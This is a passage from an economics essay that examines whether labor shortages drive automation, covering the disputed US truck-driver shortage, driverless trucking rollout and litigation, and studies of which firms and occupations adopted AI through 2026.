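The economists also considered whether trucking could have the kind of shortage that Arrow and Capron described, in which demand keeps growing faster than pay can catch up. Freight prices, which rise when shippers want more trucks than are available, went up and down in cycles with no sustained climb. Training is also too short to hold back supply for long. A license course takes six or seven weeks, and a Minnesota community college charged $6,000 for one in 2022. During the pandemic, when freight demand jumped, employment in long-haul truckload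 rose 11.4 percent in about two years.

Congress had requested a study of drivers' pay and safety, and the National Academies (2024), which advise the US government on science, published it that October. The report found that average pay in long-haul truckload from 2006 to 2024 was "not indicative of the wage premium one would expect" in a chronic shortage, according to Overdrive's *Trucking's driver shortage assertions 'spurious'*. It also examined freight rates from 2014 to mid-2024 for signs that trucking kept falling behind demand. It attributed constant driver turnover to carriers' business practices, according to FreightWaves' *Driver shortage claim 'spurious,' fixation on efficiency causes turnover*. ATA contested the report, according to Commercial Carrier Journal's *ATA contests new report questioning existence of driver shortage*. The report's tests are close to those of Burks and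 colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent, but I know of no comparable test that supports ATA's position.

### Turnover that looks like a shortage

Managers can feel short of drivers even when drivers are not scarce. A fleet with 1,000 seats and 90 percent yearly turnover must hire 900 drivers a year just to stay the same size. At 50 percent turnover, it would need to hire only 500 and would have fewer empty trucks, even with the same pool of recruits. Many of the 900 come from rival fleets, which must then replace them. Adding up every carrier's job advertisements would therefore greatly overstate how many more drivers the country needs.

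Burks and colleagues averaged American Trucking Associations surveys from 1996 to 2023 and found yearly driver turnover of 92.7 percent at large long-haul truckload carriers and 77.6 percent at small ones. Turnover averaged 11.8 percent for long-distance drivers at less-than-truckload carriers, which combine many customers' shipments in one trailer, and 15 percent at companies that haul their own goods. All these employers need people who can drive a tractor-trailer over long distances, so a national shortage of such people would not explain why turnover is so much higher at truckload carriers.

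Less-than-truckload drivers mostly run between their company's own terminals, while truckload drivers go wherever the next load is, at irregular hours, for pay that depends on miles. Truckload drivers quit mainly over pay and too little time at home. Even in early 2010, when other manual jobs were very hard to find, turnover at large truckload carriers was 39 percent. Monaco told a 2019 conference that the industry had a retention problem and that fleets' heavy recruiting helped keep turnover high (Overdrive, 2019).

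Carriers put up with this because it may be the cheapest way to run the business. In the model that Burks and colleagues built, a carrier chooses how many loads each truck hauls and how much to pay per load. Working a truck harder spreads its cost over more loads, but the driver gets home less and is more likely to quit. The carrier can prevent this by raising pay, or it can train replacements. The cheapest mixture has a quit rate of

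φ = P_K / (λ · P_T · (2β · P_T − 1))

where P_K is the cost of a truck, P_T the cost of training a new driver, λ the number of drivers needed per truck, and β how strongly drivers react to too much or too little work. With P_K = 5.4, P_T = 2, λ = 1 and β = 1, in arbitrary units, the quit rate is 5.4 / 6, or 90 percent. It never falls to zero as long as trucks cost money.

In the model, partial automation cuts driver jobs much more than it cuts hiring. Suppose a system can drive on some stretches of highway while the driver rests, so that a truck needs only three-quarters of a driver (λ = 0.75). The quit rate then rises to 120 percent, because the carrier works its trucks and drivers harder and doesn't raise pay enough to compensate. The equations imply that a fleet of 1,000 trucks and 1,000 drivers would shrink to about 866 trucks and 650 drivers, but would still have to hire about 780 people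 a year instead of 900. With 35 percent fewer drivers but only 13 percent fewer hires, managers might still complain of a shortage.

In February 1997 J.B. Hunt, a large carrier, raised starting pay by 35 percent, after announcing that it would close its training school and hire only experienced drivers. Turnover and crashes fell by half. Five years later the company cut starting pay back to near its old level as it moved towards hauling containers to and from trains. Burks and colleagues conclude that the higher pay was not profitable, though the change of business makes it hard to be sure. If they are right, a carrier can end its recruiting trouble by paying more, but its competitors will undercut it.

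### The government removes foreign drivers

By 2025 the shortage claim was losing its main supporters. The driver shortage dropped out of the top ten industry concerns in the yearly survey by the American Transportation Research Institute, ATA's research arm, for the first time in 21 years, according to Commercial Carrier Journal's *Bye-bye driver shortage* (2025). In October 2025, Costello told ATA's annual conference that the country had "a quality problem around drivers, much more so than an absolute number". ATA's president, Chris Spear, said there was no lack of people with licenses. Overdrive's *DOT's Duffy killed the 'driver shortage' narrative* (2025), which quotes both men, describes this as a retreat from years of larger claims. Matrack (2026), which sells truck-tracking equipment, reported that the newest shortage figure on ATA's website in July 2026 was for 2022.

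Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy denied that there was any shortage. In September 2025 he moved to stop states renewing commercial licenses for about 200,000 foreign drivers who do not live permanently in the United States. Duffy argued that these drivers accepted lower pay, and that Americans would take the jobs once those drivers were gone. The American Trucking Associations said that the market had excess capacity and that losing 200,000 drivers would not hurt. A court suspended the emergency rule in November, but in February 2026 the government issued a final rule that limits these licenses to holders of three kinds of visa, according to Commercial Carrier Journal (2026).

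The number of drivers then fell. In March 2026 Costello attributed this partly to the license rule and stricter enforcement of English-language requirements, and partly to a freight recession of nearly four years that had driven carriers out of business (Trucking Dive). By October freight rates were recovering, although the amount of truckload freight was still about 8.6 percent below its 2022 peak. Costello said the recovery was "all supply driven" (Lockridge, 2026, *Why This Trucking Recovery Is Different*). *Driver shortage and turnover outpace economic concerns in 2026 Carrier Survey* (Guthrie, 2026) reported that driver shortage and turnover had also overtaken the economy as carriers' main worry, in a survey by two firms, one of which sells recruitment advertising to carriers.

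These events resemble the end of the bracero program, when the government sent away foreign farm workers and growers could already buy a tomato harvester. The resemblance is incomplete so far, because the harvester was available in large numbers in 1965, while few driverless trucks existed in 2026 and carriers could still respond by raising pay.

### From test drives to paid freight

In May 2015 Daimler showed a truck that Nevada had licensed to drive itself on highways with a driver in the seat. In October 2016 Otto, a start-up owned by Uber, sent a load of beer about 120 miles along a Colorado interstate while the driver sat in the sleeping compartment. TuSimple, another start-up, ran a truck about 80 miles from Tucson to Phoenix in December 2021 with nobody on board, but later gave up its American business. Costello thought in 2019 that truly driverless heavy trucks were still decades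 from being normal in the industry.

Paid driverless runs on public highways began six years later, in spring 2025, when Aurora Innovation started hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with no human driving. Within weeks, Aurora put an employee back in the driver's seat as an observer at the truck manufacturer's request, but the software still drove. Later that year, it added a route of about 600 miles between Fort Worth and El Paso. Its rival Kodiak was already using driverless trucks to carry sand for an oilfield supplier on private roads in west Texas.

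Driverless trucks also required changes to federal rules. When a truck breaks down on a highway, its driver must set out warning triangles or flares within ten minutes, which is impossible with no one aboard. Aurora asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead. Federal regulators refused in December 2024 but temporarily allowed the lights in October 2025. In October 2026, they granted a further exemption from safety-equipment rules.

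California was later to allow tests of self-driving vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds, which it banned until April 28, 2026. In August the state's Department of Motor Vehicles gave the first heavy-truck permits to Aurora and Kodiak, according to Popa's *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026). Under the permits, a safety driver must sit behind the wheel, and the trucks may not test on roads with a limit of 25 miles an hour or less unless they are on a direct route between destinations. Kodiak began with a handful of trucks, mostly near its office in Mountain View. The new rules also let companies apply to run heavy trucks without a driver, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026).

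### How many trucks, and how many drivers

The United States had just under 2 million employed heavy-truck drivers in 2022, and Burks and colleagues estimate that about 313,000 of them worked in long-haul truckload. In his written testimony to the Senate, ATA's president cites 3.6 million professional truck drivers (Spear 2026). That figure is useful for arguing that the industry is important, but most of those people do not drive the long highway routes that driverless trucks are designed for.

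In 2025, Aurora planned to have hundreds of driverless trucks by the end of 2026. Suppose, generously, that all companies together had 1,000, and that each did the work of three drivers because it can run day and night. They would replace 3,000 drivers, about 1 percent of those in long-haul truckload. At 90 percent turnover, long-haul carriers hire that many people in about four days. Driverless trucks on this scale could neither end a shortage of 80,000 drivers nor cause layoffs noticeable in national statistics.

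### Whether scarcity chose the routes

The first commercial driverless truck route, which Aurora runs between Dallas and Houston, was a poor match for the jobs that carriers struggle most to fill. The cities are about 240 miles apart, so a driver can make the round trip in a day and sleep at home. Turnover is highest among drivers who spend long and unpredictable periods away. Aurora also started the route during the freight recession, when carriers had more trucks and drivers than they needed.

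Regulation clearly affected where self-driving trucks could run. Texas passed a law in 2017 allowing vehicles to operate without a human driver, while California's ban kept heavy self-driving trucks off its roads for years. California has an enormous amount of freight, but a driver shortage there would have made no difference while the ban lasted.

In the states that allow them, driverless trucks have run where driving is easiest, on divided highways in dry, mostly warm places. They also do best on fixed routes between terminals, where the company can map the road in detail and staff can load and inspect the truck at each end. Less-than-truckload drivers, who rarely quit, do similar work between their company's own terminals. Truckload drivers' irregular trips to unfamiliar loading docks are harder to automate. Burks and colleagues also point out that drivers spend a significant part of their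 time on essential tasks other than driving.

Driverless trucks have one advantage on long routes that could draw them to the jobs with the worst turnover. Federal rules let a driver spend at most 11 hours at the wheel before a 10-hour rest. At an average of 60 miles an hour, a lone driver needs almost 27 hours for a 1,000-mile trip, including the rest, while a driverless truck needs less than 17. Companies could move to longer routes for this saving even where drivers are plentiful. A shortage may have played a part in Kodiak's oilfield work, since it is often hard to find drivers for remote oilfields, but private roads with little traffic also make the driving simpler.

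A better test would compare routes within one state to see whether driverless trucks appeared sooner where carriers had more trouble recruiting. The new license rules could help because they have reduced capacity more in some places than in others. FleetOwner's *What a supply chain 'Forged in Disruption' will mean for trucking* describes tight capacity on specific corridors. If driver scarcity matters, driverless trucks should appear on those corridors before others that are equally easy to automate.

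### Vetoes and the Teamsters' lawsuit

The Teamsters, the main union of American truck drivers, wanted a law requiring a person in the cab. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill by large margins requiring a trained human operator in any self-driving truck weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, writing that existing law already gave regulators enough authority, and he vetoed a similar bill a year later. ATA had published its record shortage estimates only two or three years before these bills, but they had not convinced most of the state's legislators that no one would lose a job to self-driving trucks.

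After the Department of Motor Vehicles lifted its ban, Teamsters California (2026) announced a lawsuit on August 5, days before the first permits. The union argues that the department skipped an economic study that California requires for regulations with an impact above $50 million, and that it failed to weigh the danger to other road users. It has asked the court to repeal the rules. The outcome may depend on how many years of economic effects the department had to consider, since a handful of test trucks with drivers on board will eliminate few jobs in their first year.

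Bonk's *The California Teamsters Union Is Suing The State Over Self-Driving Trucks* (2026) puts the number of jobs the union says are at risk at around 400,000, while Carscoops' *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (2026) gives half that. The larger figure combines two groups of drivers. According to the complaint, which Carscoops quotes, the trucks could "eventually wipe out the jobs of more than 200,000 employee semi-truck drivers" in California, and a similar number of self-employed drivers of medium-sized trucks "could also be impacted".

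Neither number is a forecast. The first is roughly the number of people in the state who do the job, including local drivers whose work driverless trucks cannot yet do. The second looks high, because Burks and Monaco counted only about 878,000 employed drivers of light and delivery trucks nationwide in 2017.

The companies still use the shortage argument, although ATA no longer gives a number. In *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, Jenkins (2026) reports that the industry says driverless trucks will save lives and help with a driver shortage, while critics say they are dangerous and will replace workers. R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), an opinion article from a think tank that favors free markets, calls the Teamsters' suit obstructionist and contrasts it with the union's record of adapting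 to new technology.

High turnover supports the companies' case less than it might seem to. A fleet that loses most of its drivers every year can shrink without dismissing anyone, but many drivers who quit one carrier go to another. Burks and Monaco found that drivers are somewhat more likely to stay in their occupation than some other manual workers. If every carrier automated its long routes at about the same time, drivers who quit would have nowhere to move, much like the older telephone operators who had made a career of the switchboard.

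## Which firms and occupations took up AI first, 2017 to 2026

Driverless trucks were still too rare in 2026 to show which jobs AI reaches first, but other kinds of AI had spread much further. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45 percent of American workers used generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request, in their jobs in May 2026. Some firms had taken up older kinds of AI, such as image recognition, years earlier. Economists can therefore test whether short-staffed firms and occupations take up AI first.

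### German firms that could not fill their posts

The most direct evidence on firms comes from Germany. Carioli and colleagues used the Mannheim Innovation Panel, a yearly survey of firms in manufacturing, mining, utilities and business services such as transport, finance and consulting. It excludes hospitals, care homes and schools. In the 2018 round, firms reported how many of their 2017 openings they had left unfilled, filled late, or filled with someone who lacked the required skills. The economists counted all three as a shortage, which is looser than the strict definition because it includes jobs that were filled late.

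In the 2019 round, firms said whether they used AI and when they had started. The economists dropped firms that already used it before 2017, so that no firm could have started using AI before its shortage. Of the remaining 2,973 firms, 86 had taken up AI.

About 37 percent of the firms had a labor shortage. Of these, 4.2 percent adopted AI (roughly 46 of 1,095), compared with 2.1 percent of the rest (roughly 40 of 1,878). But the short-staffed firms were also larger, typically with about 39 employees compared with 19, and larger firms adopt AI more often whether or not they can hire. Carioli and colleagues adjusted for size, industry, age, research spending, the share of graduates, recent investment in production technology and earlier shortages in the same kind of firm. This reduced the gap from 2.1 percentage points to about 1.2, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

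The result is clearer on the main measure, the number of posts a firm could not fill, which uses a logarithmic scale that gives the first post more weight than the tenth. A firm of average size with no unfilled posts had a 2.4 percent chance of adopting AI, and five unfilled posts nearly doubled that chance, adding about 2.2 percentage points. Five more employees would have added only 0.2 points, so firm size alone does not explain the effect. Even so, more than 95 percent of short-staffed firms did not adopt AI.

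### Testing the two instruments

A firm's plans for AI could have caused its labor shortage in 2017. A manufacturer that decided to build an image-recognition system but couldn't find people to program it would report unfilled posts in one survey and AI in the next, although it never adopted AI to replace anyone. Carioli and colleagues therefore used two instrumental variables, which should affect a firm's use of AI only through its hiring.

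The first was the number of people who worked for bankrupt firms in the same district in 2017. When a local employer fails, its staff look for new jobs, so other firms can hire more easily. Doubling the number of these workers did lower the measure of shortage, but by less than 2 percent.

The second instrument was the average number of vacancies at firms in the same district and the same narrow industry. A firm has more trouble hiring when its neighbors are looking for the same workers. Having 10 percent more vacancies nearby raised the measure of shortage by about 6 percent. Nearly all the information in the estimate comes from this instrument.

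The instruments pass the two standard tests. Together they predict shortages well, with a test statistic of 222 where 10 is a common minimum, and their separate estimates for AI do not differ significantly (p = 0.30). The second result is weak evidence, because the first instrument predicts shortages so weakly that the test would be unlikely to detect a difference.

Neither test can show that nearby vacancies affect a firm's AI use only through its own hiring trouble. When an industry is booming in a district, its firms have many vacancies, but they also have money to invest and can see what their rivals are buying. The economists also calculated the vacancy average from the same survey. Germany has about 400 districts and hundreds of narrow industries, so many district-industry groups must contain only a few surveyed firms. If a firm's own vacancies count towards its group's average, the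 instrument partly measures those vacancies, which it was supposed to replace.

The size of the result is also a reason for caution. Using the instruments roughly doubled the estimated effect of unfilled posts and raised the estimated effect of having any shortage from 1.2 percentage points to 6.2. The average effect on short-staffed firms cannot be that large, because only 4.2 percent of them adopted AI, so shortages added at most 4.2 points. The larger figure might apply to a minority of firms whose hiring depends heavily on local competition, or local vacancies might influence AI adoption other than through shortages. The direction of the effect is believable, but the estimate without instruments is a better guide to its size.

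### Which shortages went with AI

The link between shortages and AI holds only for some kinds of worker. Carioli and colleagues found that having more hard-to-fill posts was associated with more AI among firms that had been looking for university graduates. Among other firms, the relationship was small and negative, and for adoption itself it was indistinguishable from zero. The results were much the same when the researchers split firms by whether they were looking for people trained in computing, mathematics, science or engineering.

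This fits the rule that a shortage leads firms to automate only if a machine can do the missing workers' jobs. A warehouse short of drivers in 2018 could not have replaced them with an image-recognition program. Carioli and colleagues take the result to mean that AI can ease shortages of highly skilled staff as well as automate routine work.

The result can also be read less favorably, because firms that look for computer scientists are often preparing to build AI. The comparison by type of worker does not use the instruments meant to deal with this problem. It also records which qualifications a firm was looking for, not which of its posts stayed empty, so a firm that wanted one engineer and failed to find ten packers would count as a short-staffed firm with graduate vacancies. In addition, 54 percent of the adopters used AI in the products or services they sold, which may not fill any vacancy,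 as when a camera maker adds face recognition to its cameras.

AI also changed a great deal between 2018 and 2026, so the survey's later rounds, in 2021, 2023 and 2025, are useful. Firms that had any shortage in 2017 were 4.2 percentage points more likely to report AI in at least one of these rounds, and the gap is almost the same among firms that had not adopted AI by 2019. Whether a firm had a shortage mattered more than how many posts it could not fill.

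The link between shortages and AI use therefore outlasted the first generation of tools. But a firm with an empty post in 2017 had presumably filled or abandoned it long before first trying a chatbot in 2023. A shortage that still predicts AI use six years later probably reflects something lasting about the firm. The firm may be in a place where workers are always scarce, which would support the economic claim, or it may be ambitious and always hiring, which would not support it.

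### Growing firms, managers' intentions and the reverse effect

Evidence from software suggests that growth is part of the explanation. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) examines 5,414 multinational firms that already used GitHub, a platform where programmers store and review code. In January 2023 GitHub began selling companies an AI assistant, GitHub Copilot, which suggests and explains code. Before Copilot existed, the firms that would buy it early were already hiring more people each month than the others. They were also larger and had more technical staff. A firm that hires quickly has more unfilled posts at any moment even when applicants are plentiful, as does a trucking company with high turnover.

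Raymond and Dillon found that firms that adopted Copilot advertised fewer technical jobs, but that each advertisement stayed up as long as before. They conclude that these firms wanted fewer workers, and that hiring had not become easier. If the firms had bought Copilot to cover posts they could not fill, the slowest searches should have disappeared and the average advertisement should have come down sooner.

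In the summer of 2026, Rost and Stephany surveyed German managers at 1,435 firms in manufacturing and the information economy for *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026). The managers imagined that they needed extra capacity for a long time and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring an entry-level employee. About half, chosen at random, read about standardized tasks, such as data maintenance and simple research, while the others read about tasks that need judgment, such as advising individual customers.

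Managers who read about judgment tasks were much less willing to use AI, by 0.54 points. The managers also rated how hard it was to recruit entry-level staff, from 1 to 5. This difficulty was not randomly assigned. Each one-point increase in it went with 0.066 points more willingness to use AI at firms short of people with vocational training, and 0.052 points less at firms short of graduates. Neither figure is significant at the 5 percent level. Managers who had trouble recruiting were just as reluctant as others to give AI the more complex tasks.

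This doesn't rule out an effect of shortages. Across the full scale, the estimated effect of a shortage of vocational staff is 0.26 points, half the effect of the task itself, though the 1,210 complete answers may be too few to establish it. But Carioli and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which shortages of graduates mattered and other shortages did not. The results may differ because the question here was about entry-level work, and about intentions rather than purchases. Previous use of AI mattered more than either kind of shortage. Managers who used it at least several times a week were 0.39 points more willing to choose it over a new employee.

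Rost and Stephany also asked managers how AI would affect hiring over the next two years. About 31 percent expected to hire fewer entry-level employees because of it, and 5.5 percent expected to hire more. Among firms whose revenue had fallen and who expected it to fall again, 42 percent expected to hire fewer. Shrinking firms seldom have trouble filling posts, so they are not the employers the shortage argument describes. Their managers may also be blaming AI for cuts they would make anyway.

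In *How do structural trends affect labour shortages and mismatch?*, Dorville, Filippucci and Marcolin studied AI's effect on labor shortages across 34 sectors in 26 member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Labor markets became less tight where AI that replaces labor spread, as they did where import competition grew. Digital technology in general and the move away from fossil fuels made them tighter. The comparison covers 2010 to 2019, before generative AI, according to the OECD's *From symptoms to solutions*, which summarizes the research.

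AI can lower labor market tightness either by doing the work of missing staff or by putting existing staff out of work. Employers could cite this finding as proof that AI relieves shortages, but it is equally consistent with the job losses that unions fear.

Comparing shortages and AI use at a single date can be misleading, because a sector where AI has already replaced many workers may no longer look short of them, even if a shortage was the original reason for using AI. Carioli and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring shortages before AI use. The evidence on occupations is weaker because there is no good record of shortages by occupation just before generative AI appeared.

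### Which occupations use AI

The best figures on AI use by occupation come from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of American adults that Bick and colleagues run. They questioned almost 14,000 workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker named their occupation and saw a list of its ten most important tasks from a government-sponsored database, then marked which tasks they did and which they regularly used generative AI for.

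The table shows these figures alongside signs of shortage. Few vacancy statistics exist by occupation, so the signs are mostly for whole sectors. They come from two studies of OECD countries. *From symptoms to solutions* reports that shortages were still high at the end of 2024, especially in health care and in information and communication technology. *Labour shortages and labour market inequalities* lists health care and transport among the sectors with persistently high shortages in every country it covers. For care aides and truck drivers, the table shows AI use for a central task, not for the whole occupation.

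| Occupation | Sign of shortage | American workers who use generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Public relations specialists (mostly writing) | Some: tightness rose fast in professional services | 80.4% |
| Software developers | Yes: technology sector still short in late 2024 | 78.8% |
| Construction equipment operators | Some: poor conditions put off applicants in construction | 60.7% |
| Customer service representatives | None | 30.1% |
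| Data entry keyers | None | 26.7% |
| Medical secretaries | Yes, for health care as a whole | 16.8% |
| Painters | Some: as for equipment operators | 10.4% |
| Licensed practical nurses | Yes: health care short in every country studied | 10.4% |
| Care aides | Yes: as for nurses | 0% for measuring patients' vital signs and the like |
| Truck drivers | Disputed: transport short in every country studied, but no lasting shortage in American pay data | 0% for driving trucks and other vehicles at work sites |

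The order of adoption does not follow the shortages. Occupations from short-staffed sectors are near the top and at the bottom of the table, and the two with no sign of shortage are in the middle. Nurses and software developers both work in sectors that the OECD identifies as short-staffed, yet developers are more than seven times as likely to use AI. The two construction jobs have the same sign of shortage but very different rates of AI use.

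Some of the figures are rough. Bick and colleagues include any occupation with at least 20 respondents. At that minimum, a rate of 60 percent has a margin of error of more than 20 points either way. The surprising figure for construction equipment operators could be partly chance. The survey also misses AI that workers don't notice. Its figures are for generative AI, which does not include the software that drives trucks, but that software is still too rare to change the table.

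The top occupations are similar in *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026), which uses a different measure of generative AI and ranks computer programmers first, followed by technical writers and then writers and authors. In South Korea, 51.8 percent of workers use generative AI for work, according to *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026). Use is highest in professional, managerial and office jobs and much lower among service, sales and manual workers. South Korean employers have been quick to buy robots for manual work, which generative AI mostly can't do.

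AI adoption also kept growing as the tools improved, even while labor shortages eased. The share of American workers using generative AI in their jobs rose from 33 percent in August 2024 to 45 percent in May 2026, according to Equitable Growth's survey summary *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The OECD reported in 2026 that labor markets in its member countries had become less tight over the past year, although some shortages persisted.

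### How well AI exposure predicts use

AI exposure is a better, though far from perfect, guide to the order in which occupations took up AI. Exposure scores estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or greatly speed up. In one well-known version, researchers judged whether a program as capable as GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, could at least double a worker's productivity on each task. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that meet this standard.

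Bick and colleagues compared six such scores with actual use. The best one explained 53 percent of the variation in use between occupations, and the broadest version of the GPT-4 score explained 50 percent. A score from 2018, designed for machine learning in general, explained less than 1 percent. So a score predicts adoption only if it describes the kind of AI people are using.

AI's low price helps explain why exposure to AI matters more than a labor shortage. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of firms' spending, found that the firms most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labor spending with about three cents of AI spending. The saving is so large that a shortage hardly affects the decision to adopt AI, whereas it does affect the decision to buy an industrial robot.

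The remaining half of the variation is where a shortage might still play a part. Bick and colleagues describe a worker's decision with a simple rule. The worker uses AI for a task if

g > μ + ξ + ε

where g is the gain in productivity, μ is any barrier that everyone doing the task faces, such as a rule about confidential records, ξ is a barrier particular to the worker, such as lack of practice, and ε covers everything else. Exposure scores estimate only g. A shortage does not appear in the rule, but it could enter through g, if overworked staff get more out of an hour saved, or through μ, if a desperate employer relaxes its rules.

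Hard-to-staff occupations in health care use AI less than their exposure predicts, which is the opposite of what we would expect if shortages sped up adoption. Based on the GPT-4 score, medical secretaries should have an adoption rate of 61 percent, but their actual rate is 16.8 percent. Workers who prepare medical documents use AI for that task about half as often as predicted, and those who evaluate patients' conditions use it less than a quarter as often. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes hold them back. A staff shortage removes neither obstacle, and it might make a hospital less willing to spare people to test new software.

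Other occupations fit the idea somewhat better. The ten that use AI much more than predicted include information security analysts, network administrators and special education teachers, the one group in which Veneri found a convincing shortage in the 1990s. The ten furthest below the prediction include receptionists, bank tellers, customer service representatives and data entry keyers, jobs that employers rarely describe as hard to fill. This is the best evidence in the occupational data that shortages play a role. But chief executives, chauffeurs and laundry workers also use AI more than predicted. Bick and colleagues' simpler explanation is that people who decide for themselves how to do their work are freer to try new tools.

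Most of the variation in AI use is between people who do the same job. A worker's detailed occupation explains less than 18 percent of the differences in who uses AI, so a national shortage, or anything else a whole occupation shares, cannot explain more than that. Some people use AI for many more of their tasks than others do, and Bick and colleagues think practice is one reason. Users with at least six months' experience used AI for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation with similar numbers of tasks.

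The survey also counts only workers who use AI, so it misses work that AI has taken over entirely. Suppose 30 of a call center's 100 agents use AI to draft replies. The company then buys a program that answers half the calls by itself, and lets 50 agents go. If 15 of the remaining 50 use AI, the rate is still 30 percent. Finding out where AI has replaced workers therefore requires data on jobs. The survey could understate AI use among nurses too, because they may not think of a hospital's AI for predicting which patients will deteriorate as a tool they use.

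### What has happened to jobs

The clearest fall in employment is in call centers. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, reported that the number of call center workers worldwide was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline started in rich countries at about the time AI chatbots spread, though timing alone can't show that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, about half of the call center workers who moved to new jobs found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for lower pay. Customer service had no sign of shortage in the table above, so if AI caused the decline, it has removed jobs that people were willing to do.

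Evidence for exposed occupations in general is mixed, and most of it concerns young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 19 percent behind that of their peers, with no comparable gap for experienced workers. The Banque de France (2026) reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* that companies in France have cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but that total employment has not visibly fallen. A Statistics Canada study reported by Head Topics (2026) found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Canadian employers had also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI.

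The occupations most exposed to AI have other things in common, which complicates all such comparisons. Many can be done from home, and Rost and Stephany cite research in which the link between AI and junior hiring weakens after accounting for this. Many are in technology, where companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. Among firms in Raymond and Dillon's study that never bought Copilot, the monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7 percent at the start of 2022 to 1.8 percent at the end of 2024. The two economists estimate that such general slumps account for at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022.

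Raymond and Dillon used the timing of contract reviews to isolate the effect of AI. Large companies review their GitHub contracts on a fixed schedule, set before Copilot existed. It is easier to buy a new product during a review, when the lawyers, security staff and buyers are already meeting. A year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and they hired fewer technical workers. For firms that bought Copilot because of the timing of a review, Raymond and Dillon estimate that it reduced technical hiring by 29 percent, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. It had no effect on the number of people who left or were dismissed.

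The fall in hiring was almost entirely in entry-level jobs that consisted mostly of writing code. Hiring of junior software engineers dropped by about 40 percent, while hiring of experienced ones did not change. As in the German factories that bought robots, the people harmed were those who had not yet started work.

Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found signs of the same pattern in US data on the whole workforce. Since chatbots arrived, the chance of finding a job or changing jobs has fallen more for workers highly exposed to AI than for others. Even if these occupations had shortages before, employers in them now seem to have plenty of applicants to choose from.

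*AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber 2026), a US Federal Reserve study, examined online job advertisements from about a million firms between September 2023 and November 2025. Firms and industries that used more AI did not go on to advertise fewer jobs, and some advertised slightly more. The estimates for individual firms are precise enough to exclude a sizable fall. But the study counted all of a firm's advertisements together, and Liu and Webber point out that this could hide cuts in some occupations offset by growth in others.

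Their result can be reconciled with that of Raymond and Dillon, who likewise found no change in the total number of technical staff in the first year. Copilot reduced hiring by less than 0.2 percent of a firm's workforce each quarter, which is easy to miss in total staff numbers, though recent computing graduates would notice it.

Software is the occupation closest to what the shortage argument predicts. Employers complained for years that they could not find enough programmers, and programmers were among the first to use AI widely. But if the hiring figures since then are a guide, employers were mostly complaining about a lack of experienced people, while AI first took over beginners' work. A software company can therefore be short of senior engineers while turning away graduates. Those graduates would have become senior engineers, so AI that relieves a shortage of beginners today could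 worsen the shortage of experienced staff later.

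## Surveys and experiments on public acceptance, 2017 to 2026

Even if shortages have little effect on which occupations AI reaches first, people might be readier to accept AI in a job such as nursing if they hear that employers cannot find enough workers. A search of the literature up to late 2026 found no survey experiment that tested this by telling some respondents a job was hard to fill. Researchers have, however, tested other messages about automation and asked people which jobs they would let AI do. Their results suggest how much the shortage argument could increase acceptance, and for which jobs.

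### An experiment that would test the argument

Suppose survey respondents read a short news story about a nursing home that has 100 care aides and is buying machines to lift residents. The home and the machines are the same in every story, but half the stories add that 20 posts have been empty for a year. The stories also vary in whether they promise no layoffs, announce ten, or don't mention layoffs. Respondents then say whether the home is right to buy the machines, whether the government should limit them, and whether they would sign a petition against them.

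| Both stories in the pair | Only one mentions the empty posts, and its readers are more favorable | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Promise no layoffs | Yes | The shortage matters for some reason other than job security, such as concern for residents who lack help |
| Announce ten layoffs | Yes | A shortage makes layoffs more acceptable |
| Leave layoffs out | Yes | The argument works in the form employers usually give it |

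The experiment needs the sentences about layoffs because people who read about unfilled jobs will probably assume that nobody is losing work. If mentioning unfilled jobs raises support only when the story leaves out layoffs, the argument appeals to people because of that assumption. An employer that later laid people off could then expect to lose the support it had gained.

The survey would have to be large. Let p be the share of people who want the government to step in, and d the smallest difference between two stories that the researchers want to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance, each story needs about

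n = 15.7 · p · (1 − p) / d²

readers. With p = 0.64 and a difference of 5 percentage points (d = 0.05), that is about 1,450 readers per story, or 8,700 for all six. Testing whether the empty posts matter 5 points more when nobody is dismissed than when ten people are takes twice as many readers per story, because it compares two differences.

People may also guess what the researchers want to hear. *Countering Public Opposition to Immigration* (Facchini, Margalit and Nakata, 2021) tested arguments for immigration in Japan in a way meant to avoid this. Participants thought they were in a study of text comprehension, and the material included information about problems that immigration could ease, such as labor shortages and the need for elder care. The same method would work for testing arguments for robots.

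Immigration also provides the closest evidence that a shortage can affect public judgment. Kawakami et al. ran experiments in England and Japan in which people judged invented immigrants who differed in skill and in how much employers needed their kind of work. People generally preferred highly skilled immigrants, but they accepted low-skilled workers in high-demand occupations at least as readily as highly skilled workers in low-demand ones. So people do seem to consider whether employers need workers. It is less clear that this applies to machines, because an immigrant care worker fills one post, whereas a care home that has found a good machine can also use it in posts that are already filled.

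### When a news story blames automation for layoffs

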